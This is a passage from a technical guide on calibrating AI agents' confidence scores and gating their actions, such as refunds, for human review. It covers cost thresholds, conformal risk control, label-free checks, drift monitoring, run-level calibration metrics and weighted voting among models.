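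Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties. Temperature scaling can reorder decisions when there are more than two options. Suppose one call gives its chosen amount a probability of 0.62 and two alternatives 0.19 each, while another call gives its chosen amount 0.60 and one alternative 0.40. A temperature of 2 changes the chosen amounts' scores to 0.47 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

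Fitting a separate correction for each group of decisions can improve the overall ranking. Laya's average confidence on questions with 12 options was 0.95, but only 72% of its answers were right, while on questions with three to five options it was slightly underconfident. Khan and Misri found that using one temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039. An agent's refund and address-change tools could likewise need different corrections. Lin and colleagues found that pooling the steps of long runs can also hide overconfidence that appears only late, which is a problem for the whole-run corrections in the next section.

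Before trusting any of these differences, the operator should check whether chance could explain them. Even a perfectly calibrated score would often have an ECE above 0.1 on 25 decisions. In Khan and Misri's simulations, the 95th percentile of ECE for such a score was 0.20 with 25 decisions and 0.05 with 681.

### A threshold from the costs

Let L be the cost of executing a wrong action, r the cost of a review that catches it, and p the chance that the action is right. Executing the action costs (1 − p)L on average, and reviewing it costs r. Execution is cheaper when:

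(1 − p)L < r, or p > 1 − r/L

Suppose a wrong refund costs $200, including the time to sort it out, and a review costs $5. The agent should execute a refund without review only if the probability that the refund is right is above 1 − 5/200 = 0.975.

This rule is expensive when the score is overconfident. Suppose calls that score 0.98 are right only 88% of the time. The gate executes them at an average loss of 0.12 × $200 = $24 each, while a review costs $5. Over a thousand such calls, the operator loses $19,000 more than by reviewing them all. Applying the temperature of 2 from the earlier example would have lowered the score to 0.875, and the gate would have sent these calls to a person.

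The threshold should change with the size of the refund. It is 0.75 if a mistake costs $20 and 0.9975 if it costs $2,000. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, a review prevents less loss, so the threshold for a $200 mistake falls to 1 − 5/(0.8 × 200), or about 0.969.

An operator whose costs are the same for every call can instead try every threshold on labelled decisions and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Khan and Misri did this, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a review as 0.1. With a single threshold on Laya's raw scores, the average cost on new items was 0.103, slightly more than the 0.100 of sending everything to a person. Correcting each group's scores first lowered it to 0.090. Keeping the raw scores but setting a separate threshold for each group saved, at best, about as much, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. A calibrated score is still needed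 if L changes from call to call.

### Guarantees on the error rate

Some operators set a limit on errors instead of putting a price on each one. If they pick the loosest threshold that met the limit on past decisions, errors on new decisions tend to exceed it, because the threshold met the limit partly by luck. Khan and Misri aimed for an error rate of at most 10% and repeated the test with ten different splits of the data.

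| Gate | Items accepted | Errors among accepted items | Repeats within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, raw scores | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| One threshold, scores corrected by group | 46.3% | 10.5% | 0 of 10 |
| A threshold for each group, raw scores | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4 of 10 |

A guarantee about the error rate must allow for luck in the sample, and this allowance is large when errors are rare. Suppose an operator checks 300 accepted refunds and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the 2.5% in the earlier example, the operator would need to check 119 accepted refunds and find no errors, or 188 and find one.

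Conformal risk control, a method that Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, apply to the arguments of tool calls, includes a margin of its own. From n labelled decisions, it chooses the loosest threshold at which:

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

α is the limit on the error rate. The method adds 1 to count the next decision as if it were an error. Even if none of the n labelled decisions is an error, the lowest limit the method can support is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 labelled decisions.

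That guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled decisions, and it limits errors as a share of all decisions. If the gate accepts 40% of refunds, and 1% of all refunds are accepted in error, then 2.5% of the accepted refunds are errors. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) addresses the error rate among accepted answers, which is harder to control because it can go up or down as the threshold rises. *CORA* (2026) applies risk control to the actions a phone-operating agent executes, and the user sets the limit on harm.

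No method can meet every limit without reviews. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of decisions that any gate must hold back. If a share μ of all decisions is wrong and μ is above α, that share is:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Of the hundred refunds in the first section, 24 were wrong. To keep errors among accepted refunds to 2.5%, 22% of refunds would have to go to review even if the score perfectly separated wrong refunds from correct ones.

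All these guarantees depend on future decisions resembling the labelled ones. Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets. When the new data came from the same dataset, none of the 80 gates that passed the most sensitive test exceeded its limit. When Kotte moved gates to a different dataset, 14 of 16 exceeded a 10% limit. These were severe conditions, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions. Adjusting the threshold after each accepted answer also failed in 14 of 16 cases.

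Kotte proved that a gate that receives outcomes only for the decisions it accepts can't guarantee that it will stay within its error limit under every possible change, unless it accepts nothing. A gate that also received the outcomes of rejected answers stayed within the limit in all 16 cases. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested another method with a 30% error limit on a live stream of questions. The method acted on 90.9% of the questions and stayed within the limit in all 20 runs, but the error rate without any gate was already below 29%.

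### Pricing checks that need no labels

Other checks can replace the token score in such a gate. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) uses checks that don't require knowing the right answer. In a re-solve, a model solves the problem again and the software checks whether the two answers match. In a backward probe, one model writes reasoning that leads to the proposed answer, and another tries to recover the answer from that reasoning.

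The PriceCheck method assigns each check three numbers: how often it agrees with right answers, how often it agrees with wrong ones, and how much it costs to run.

| Check | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solve, 8-billion-parameter model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 5,384 |
| Re-solve, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 79.5% | 10.6% | 4,801 |
| Backward probe, 8-billion-parameter model | 70.1% | 10.8% | 1,034 |
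| P(True) above a threshold | 72.5% | 54.5% | 0 |
| Average log-probability above a threshold | 61.9% | 30.3% | 0 |

A schedule combines checks into a rule, such as accepting an answer after two matching re-solves and rejecting it after three that don't match. Let p be the chance that one re-solve matches. The chance of getting k more matches before j more mismatches is:

f(k, j) = p f(k − 1, j) + (1 − p) f(k, j − 1)

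The value is 1 when no more matches are needed and 0 when no more mismatches are allowed. Using each p from the table gives the chance that the schedule accepts a right answer, a₁, and a wrong one, a₀. If a share π of all answers is right, then:

coverage = πa₁ + (1 − π)a₀

error rate among accepted answers = (1 − π)a₀ / coverage

The formula for f assumes that repeated checks are independent, but they often are not. If re-solves by the larger model were independent, three in a row would match 52% of the right answers and only 0.07% of the wrong ones. In the data, requiring three matches accepted 72% of all answers, including 3 of the 99 wrong ones. PriceCheck can fit a wider distribution to allow for this dependence in a single check, but it still treats the stages of a schedule as independent.

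Using 100 labelled answers, Lee and colleagues predicted the coverage of 118 schedules with a rank correlation of 0.97. Their predictions of error rates were off by about one percentage point, which is too inaccurate for a limit of 1.5%. The 100 answers also had to include at least eight wrong ones. At the error rate in this study, finding eight would require labelling about 190 answers on average.

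PriceCheck therefore makes the final choice with a statistical test on separate labelled answers. For each schedule, the test computes the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. A schedule passes if that probability is below 5% divided by 23, the number of schedules. The division corrects for choosing among many schedules. At a limit of 1.5%, a schedule needs at least 406 accepted answers to pass, even with no errors, compared with 199 if it were the only candidate.

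Lee and colleagues tested this on 2,326 answers to 500 math problems from five versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. Of these answers, 4.3% were wrong. They divided the data in 15 ways, each time holding out either one version of the model or half of the problems. The table shows results for a 1.5% limit. Coverage counts as zero wherever no rule passed. The last column compares the methods when each accepts the same number of answers, 10,504 in total across the 15 divisions.

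| Method | Divisions where a rule passed | Average coverage | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck | 15 of 15 | 76.1% | 44 |
| Language model as judge | 15 of 15 | 71.9% | 60 |
| Model trained to grade reasoning steps | 15 of 15 | 66.6% | 97 |
| Classifier trained on the calibration labels | 3 of 15 | 8.4% | 123 |
| Average log-probability | 0 of 15 | 0% | 295 |
| P(True) | 0 of 15 | 0% | 372 |

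The error rate on held-out answers stayed below 1.5% in all 15 divisions for PriceCheck. The average log-probability ranked answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71, but neither token-based score had a threshold that was safe enough at any limit from 0.5% to 2%.

PriceCheck's lead depends on the limit and the token budget. At a 2% limit, the judge accepted 80.8% of answers, compared with 78.9% for PriceCheck. Counting matches among 16 re-solves reached PriceCheck's coverage but used 5.7 times as many tokens. PriceCheck generated about 15,000 tokens per answer, while the token-based scores generated none.

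The guarantee is weaker than it appears from the table, because the test treats all answers as independent even though there were nearly five per problem. For the schedule that accepts after two matches and rejects after three mismatches, the 95% upper limit on the error rate was 0.91%. Counting each problem once raised that limit to 1.64%, above the target. When the researchers kept only one answer per problem for the test, no schedule passed in any of 300 trials at 1.5%. In another experiment, they used separate problems to choose the candidate schedules. This left fewer answers for the test, and a schedule passed in only 10 of 20 repeats.

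These results came from math answers, so an operator would need to take new measurements for refunds. If an agent rarely varies its calls, a second attempt would probably match its wrong refunds nearly as often as its right ones. A different model that calculates the amount without seeing the proposed call might be a better check.

### Monitoring for drift

Once the gate is running, the operator should keep labelling a random sample of decisions, including accepted ones, and compare accuracy with the corrected score in each score band. Suppose the operator audits 100 refunds a week with scores above 0.975. If the true error rate for these refunds were 2.5%, the audit would find seven or more errors in only about one week in 77. Finding seven is therefore a good reason to send all refunds to review until the operator has fitted a new correction.

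Accuracy in a band can change after a model update, which may alter the scores, or after the operator adds a tool that allows new kinds of mistakes. It can also change with the users. When Khan and Misri put their test messages in capital letters, Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The correction fitted on ordinary text lowered the ECE to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116. A wave of angry customers could affect the refund agent similarly.

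Operators can detect some changes before any new labels arrive. If the share of accepted refunds jumps from 60% to 75% overnight, the scores or the requests have changed, and the operator should check a sample before trusting the old threshold.

Rare, high-stakes actions are the hardest to monitor because they barely affect the overall figures. If refunds are 5% of an agent's calls, 20% of them could be wrong when the overall error rate is only 1%. Rahman and colleagues had only 91 examples of one rare type of argument, login credentials, across six models. That was enough to support a limit of about 3% on the error rate, but a 1% limit would have required about 300 examples. Pooling rare types gives a limit for the pool as a whole, which any single type could still exceed.

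For refunds where a mistake costs $2,000, the threshold is 0.9975. Showing that accepted calls are that reliable requires 1,197 accepted calls with no errors. An agent that makes ten such refunds a month would need ten years to collect that many, so a person should review every one of these refunds.

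## Scoring a run of many steps

An operator can't work out how often whole runs succeed from the accuracy of each step alone, because that also depends on whether errors fall in the same runs. Suppose the refund agent takes ten steps to close a case, and each step is right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, all ten steps are right in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs. If the errors always fall in the same runs, the figure is 95%. If no run has more than one error, it is 50%.

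### Why step scores don't combine

Lin and colleagues prove the general point with an agent whose two steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed only on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the run never succeeds. A score of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but the product of the scores, 0.25, is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

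For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.95, this rises from 0.9025 to 0.95 as ρ goes from 0 to 1. For longer runs there is an exact product, but it uses different numbers:

P(all T steps succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q_t is the chance that step t succeeds given that every earlier step did. These chances are hard to estimate late in a run, because few runs get that far without an error. If an operator labels 200 runs and every q_t is 0.95, about 126 runs reach step 10 without an error, and about 16 reach step 50.

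Lin and colleagues measured the difference on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as right if it didn't lengthen an expert planner's route to the goal. Multiplying the accuracy of each step gave a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but the actual rate was 62%. For 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. The product was too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

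Multiplying an agent's confidence scores can overstate the chance that a whole run succeeds. If an agent gives each of ten steps a score of 0.95 but is right only 85% of the time, the product is 0.60, yet only 20% of its runs succeed if its errors are independent. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence affected the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

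All these products assume that one failed step ruins the run. But many agents retry a failed search or correct a wrong entry, so it is usually better to estimate the run's chance of success directly and check that estimate against the final outcome.

### Checking the forecast at every step

The trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which Lin and colleagues propose, does this. At each checkpoint, such as the end of a step, the software records the current estimate that the run will succeed. When the run ends, it pairs every one of those estimates with the final outcome, 1 or 0. It then sorts all the pairs into bins and computes:

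TC-ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |success rate in bin m − average estimate in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of pairs in bin m and n is the total. The metric needs no labels for individual steps.

The weakness of TC-ECE is that errors at different points in a run can cancel. Suppose an agent estimates a 70% chance of success at each of 200 checkpoints. Of the 100 early checkpoints, 90 belong to runs that succeed, and of the 100 late ones, 50 do. Overall, 70% of the checkpoints belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero, even though the late estimates are 20 percentage points too high.

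This happened in the researchers' own tests, where an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps. The agent stated its chance of success at each step; these forecasts were not computed from token probabilities. The TC-ECE was 0.125. On average, the forecasts were 0.166 too low at the first step and 0.320 too high at the sixth.

By the sixth step, the agent's average forecast of success had fallen only slightly, from about 0.49 to about 0.45, even though the runs still going were much less likely to succeed. Across all runs 66% succeeded, but only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the sixth step did. An isotonic correction fitted on all checkpoints together lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

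Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same problem, even though it answered more of the questions correctly (72%). Its TC-ECE was 0.248, and its late forecasts were 0.61 too high, although that group had only 13 checkpoints. On ALFWorld, where runs could last 50 steps, forecasts in the last ten steps were 0.42 too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.83 too high for Llama-3.1-8B. An operator should therefore report the average forecast minus the success rate for each stage of the run, along with the number of runs that reached that stage.

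Long runs fail more often, so a monitor that only counts steps can look surprisingly good. The table compares such a monitor with the agents' own forecasts over all steps on ALFWorld.

| Estimate of the run's success | Qwen3.5-9B, TC-ECE | Qwen3.5-9B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B, TC-ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated forecast | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| The same, after isotonic correction | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
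| Product of stated step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step number alone | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Llama usually forecast a higher chance of success at checkpoints in failing runs than in successful ones, so its forecasts were worse than chance at picking out failures. The correction made them almost perfectly calibrated but nearly constant, so they still could not pick out failures. Step number is not always a strong baseline, though. On HotpotQA, where most runs took exactly three steps, its AUROC was only 0.56.

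### Features of the whole log-probability trace

An operator with log-probabilities for every step can use much more than those from the last step. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which condenses the log-probabilities of a finished run into 48 features.

| Family | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Average change in confidence between steps, largest single drop |
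| Position | 14 | Average confidence in the first step and in the last |
| Stability | 10 | How much confidence varies among the tokens of a step |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, average tokens per step |

A logistic model turns the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)))

The software fits the weights w and the constant b to past runs with known outcomes. A model with 48 weights can easily overfit a few hundred runs, so the fitting also penalises large weights (regularisation). One version keeps every feature, while the other drops many by setting their weights to zero. On average, the second version kept 14 features for SimpleQA, 23 for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 8 for HLE.

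Zhang and colleagues used about 500 runs from each dataset and tested each model on runs that were not used to fit it. Each cell below gives the ECE followed by the AUROC.

| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step average | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| Last-step average, temperature scaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Whole-trace average | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
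| Whole-trace average, temperature scaled | 0.077 / 0.691 | 0.136 / 0.643 | 0.433 / 0.570 |
| HTC, all features | 0.075 / 0.727 | 0.124 / 0.704 | 0.072 / 0.617 |
| HTC, selected features | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

HTC ranked runs better on SimpleQA and GPQA than averaging over either the last step or the whole trace. The version with selected features beat both averages by 0.05 to 0.09. Averaging over the whole trace was better than averaging over the last step only on GPQA.

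The fall in ECE on HLE, from 0.436 to 0.031, is much less impressive than it looks. Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, and almost every run on HLE fails, so a temperature-scaled score that starts high will always be far too high. HTC has a constant, b, that can shift all the scores down. Logistic scaling of the last-step average also has such a constant and would have been a fairer comparison.

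A constant score would also match HTC's Brier score of 0.09 on HLE. The published figures imply that about 10% of the HLE runs succeeded, so giving every run a score of 0.10 would produce an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

HTC still ranked the HLE runs poorly, with an AUROC of 0.644. If the scores of successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, about a fifth of the runs in the top-scoring tenth would be successful. That is twice the base rate but far too low for accepting answers automatically. An operator could correctly conclude from the calibrated scores that this agent is unreliable on such questions, but couldn't use them to pick out the few correct answers. Zhang and colleagues present one wrong HLE answer, whose score HTC cut from 0.973 to 0.052, as a success for the method. However, about nine in ten HLE runs fail, so a low score would usually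 be right for any run.

The test of which features matter calls for similar caution. It pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, and the AUROC was 0.843 with all 48 features and 0.783 with only the five structure features. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so run length probably helped the model identify which benchmark a run came from. That would raise the AUROC even if the model couldn't separate good runs from bad ones on the same benchmark.

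A fitted model's ranking of runs often carried over to new tasks even when its calibration didn't. A model with selected features, fitted on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, had the same AUROC on HLE as a model fitted on HLE (0.645), but its ECE was 0.504. Both measures carried over between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, two similar sets of factual questions. Zhang and colleagues also fitted one model on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA. It had a lower ECE than a model fitted on GAIA's 165 runs (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). An operator who uses a model fitted on other tasks will therefore probably need to recalibrate it.

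### Reading the model's internal states

The intermediate values a network computes may hold information that its final token probabilities lose. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* on agents that write Bash commands, SQL queries and Python code in up to ten turns. Programs checked the results, so the labels didn't depend on a judge model.

They compared HTC and a plain average of token probabilities with two scores based on the network's internal states. At each token, the network holds a long list of numbers, its state vector, from which it computes the next token's probabilities. Latent trajectory dynamics (LTD) measures how far and how directly this vector moves during a run. For example, one of its 28 features is the distance between the first and last vectors divided by the total distance travelled. The action representation probe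 (ARP) takes the vector at the end of each action, averages these vectors over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and feeds those to a logistic model.

| Model and task | Average token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
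| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The figures are AUROC for whole runs. HTC beat the average token probability in all nine rows, which is good evidence for using the shape of the trace as well as its mean. ARP did best in eight rows. The exception was a Bash row, and Bash had only 200 tasks, so that result may be due to chance. LTD beat HTC in five rows and lost in four, so measuring the movement of the state vector had no consistent advantage over using the log-probabilities.

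The average token probability also had some of the lowest calibration errors. Its ECE for DeepSeek on Python was 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, so it ranked outcomes little better than a constant score would.

These models are small and old by late 2026, and larger agents may differ. Mammen and colleagues also recorded only one run per task, so it is unclear what ARP detects. Because the state vector reflects the task as well as the agent's progress, the probe may mainly detect the kinds of query that a model tends to get wrong. That would still help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which of two attempts at the same task to choose. The operator also has to host the model, since providers of closed models don't return these vectors.

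### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to separate these explanations. At each step, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B wrote an action and a confidence c that the run would succeed. Training rewarded the confidence with:

1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The penalty is the same as in RLCR, the method described earlier that trains a model's confidence in a single answer, but here the target is the outcome of the whole run. The agent made six attempts at each training task, and the outcome of each attempt was the label for all its steps.

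A step in a successful run can score higher than one in a failed run because the task is easy, because the run is near its end, or because the agent can see that this attempt is going well. Only the last reason involves foresight about the attempt. Hathidara computed AUROC in four ways to distinguish these reasons.

| Measure | What it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one | Easy tasks, step number, foresight |
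| Between tasks | The average confidence for each task | Easy tasks |
| Within a task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step number, foresight |
| Within a task, same step | The same, at the same step number | Foresight |

On ALFWorld, step number alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, higher than that of the trained agents' confidence. Over the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, because every run includes those steps.

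In that early window, training raised the pooled AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the version of the reward. A control agent, trained only to write its confidence in the right format, reached 0.708. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while the agent's overall success rate stayed near 20%.

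The gain came from distinguishing between tasks. At the first step, before the agent had seen the results of any action, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 before training to between 0.642 and 0.700 after it. Within a task, early AUROC went from 0.606 to between 0.585 and 0.661, with no significant improvement in any version. Few tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the comparison could have missed a small gain. On TextWorld, a set of text games, early within-task AUROC did rise, but the control agent did about as well, so the confidence reward may not be the cause.

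The expected calibration error (ECE) over all ALFWorld steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning to state low confidence, since failed runs are long and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful runs.

On recorded runs, Hathidara compared the agent's stated confidence with the average entropy of its tokens, counting low entropy as high confidence. Before any training, token entropy was the better signal.

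| Recorded runs | Stated confidence, untrained | Token entropy, untrained | Stated confidence, trained | Token entropy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.689 | 0.660 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.399 |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 0.462 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.430 |

After adjustment for step number and output length, the untrained agent's entropy still had AUROCs of 0.707, 0.586 and 0.810 on the three tasks, so its predictive value didn't come only from the length of the run. Training made the agent's token probabilities much more concentrated, and on two of the tasks, higher probabilities then went with failure rather than success. An operator who trains an agent's stated confidence should recheck every gate that uses its log-probabilities.

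### Stopping a run in time

A warning is most useful soon after the first mistake, which often comes early. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both agents' stated confidence in the wrong action was about 0.85. In about six runs in ten, the agent later returned to its state before the mistake, but no more than one in ten of the runs with an error succeeded, because undoing the mistake had used up too many of the 50 steps.

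| Signal | Earliest point it exists | Evidence from early in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | Every step | No better than chance in the first three steps |
| Stated forecast, untrained | Every step | AUROC 0.69 in the first three steps on ALFWorld |
| Stated forecast, trained on outcomes | Every step | AUROC 0.74 to 0.79 in the same test |
| Token entropy | Every step | Useful over all steps, with no separate early figure |
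| HTC | The end of the run | None; Zhang and colleagues only propose a version for partial runs |
| LTD and ARP | In principle, after each action | None; Mammen and colleagues scored complete runs |

An operator can therefore use HTC to decide whether to accept a finished answer, but not yet to stop a run in progress. ARP would suit live monitoring because the network already computes the state vector, and the probe would add less than 0.05 milliseconds per action. But a probe fitted on averages over whole runs may work badly on the first two or three actions, so the operator would have to fit and test it on partial runs.

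Whether to step in depends on the costs of a failure and of a review as well as the chance of failure, as with the threshold for a single refund. Lin and colleagues add that two runs with the same risk can differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it may not be able to take back an email sent to the wrong person. The run score is therefore best for deciding when to hand a case to a person, while the payment still has its own gate.

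A simple version for the refund agent would fit a logistic model that predicts the outcomes of past runs from token entropy over the first three steps, then compare it with a model that uses only the type of request. If the two rank runs equally well, the entropy adds nothing beyond the difficulty of the case. More labels are unlikely to change that. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve on the calibration of the agent's raw forecasts, and 200 almost always were, but the AUROC of the fitted models barely changed at any sample size. An operator whose signal still ranks runs poorly after 200 labels should look for a different signal.

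## Adding voters and what shared errors cost

Plain voting counts each vote equally, however confident the voter is. How much the vote helps depends on how accurate the voters are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### One model many times, or several models

Self-consistency, the vote among repeated samples of one model, needs a temperature above zero so that the samples can differ. From N samples, it returns:

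ŷ = the answer y that maximizes Σ_i 1[y_i = y]

Here y_i is the answer in sample i, and 1[y_i = y] is 1 when that answer is y and 0 otherwise. The model, the prompt and the information stay the same across samples, and only the random choice of tokens varies, although one different word early on can change the reasoning that follows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the early result that made the method popular. On school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B was right 56.5% of the time with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% of the time with a vote over 40 chains.

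A panel of different models varies much more, because the models have different parameters and usually different training data and developers. The panel can therefore outvote a mistake that one of its models makes every time, which resampling that model can't do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: an odd number of voters, two options, the same accuracy p above one half for every voter, and independent votes. Independence means that if one voter gets a refund wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong too. The chance that the majority is right is then:

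P = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. If five voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine such voters the figure is 90.1%, and it approaches 100% as N grows. A majority of weak voters, however, is less accurate than a single one. If five voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 31.7% of the time.

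The size of the majority also matters. Suppose the two options are equally likely before the vote, and a voters choose one while b choose the other. The odds that the larger side is right are:

(p / (1 − p))^(a − b)

When five voters are each right 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time and a 4–1 vote 92.7%. A 3–2 vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

Split votes are common even on a very accurate panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) models 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of them. An operator who sent every split vote to a person would mostly be sending correct decisions, so the vote margin is a better guide to which decisions need review.

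### When one voter is better than the others

Majority voting can waste a good voter. Suppose three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792

The panel reaches 79.2%, well below the best voter's 90%, because the two weaker voters sometimes agree on a mistake and outvote it.

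The remedy is to give each vote a weight. A voter with accuracy p_i approves a right refund with probability p_i and a wrong one with probability 1 − p_i. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that the refund is right by p_i/(1 − p_i), and a rejection divides them by the same amount. Independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the best weight for each voter is:

w_i = ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

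The system adds the weights of the voters who approve, subtracts those of the voters who reject, and approves if the total is positive. The weights in the example are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker voters together have 0.81, so they can't outvote the best one, and the panel is right 90% of the time. It would take six voters at 60%, all in agreement, to overrule one at 90%.

The weaker voters can still help decide whether to act. If 76% of proposed refunds are right, the starting log-odds are ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15. An approval from the best voter raises them to 3.35, a probability of 0.966. The operator needs 0.975 before paying a $200 refund without review. If all three voters approve, the probability is 0.985 and the operator can pay the refund without review.

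Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no other rule does better when the voters are independent, and extend the weights to a choice among K labels:

w_i = ln((K − 1) p_i / (1 − p_i))

Agreement between voters is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong labels. With four labels, the weights in the example are 3.30, 1.50 and 1.50, so the best voter still outweighs the other two combined. With six, the two weaker voters can overrule it if they agree, by 4.03 to 3.81. This assumes that wrong votes are spread evenly and independently over the other labels. The assumption fails for refund amounts, since the full price of the order is the obvious wrong answer.

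If all voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and plain majority voting is the best rule. Weighting by accuracy therefore can't improve self-consistency, where every vote comes from the same model. Only weights that change with each answer's confidence could improve it.

An operator can estimate each p_i from labelled decisions. Ai and colleagues also estimate the accuracies from how often the models agree with one another, which needs no labels, and their weighted votes beat plain majority voting in all their tests. But if two models often make the same mistake, their agreement on it may raise their estimated accuracies.

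### The effective number of voters

Real voters make correlated errors. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' results, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The share of right votes has N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which gives it a total variance of:

(p(1 − p) / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that would be equally precise:

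N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten voters with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent voters. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many voters the operator adds. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers.

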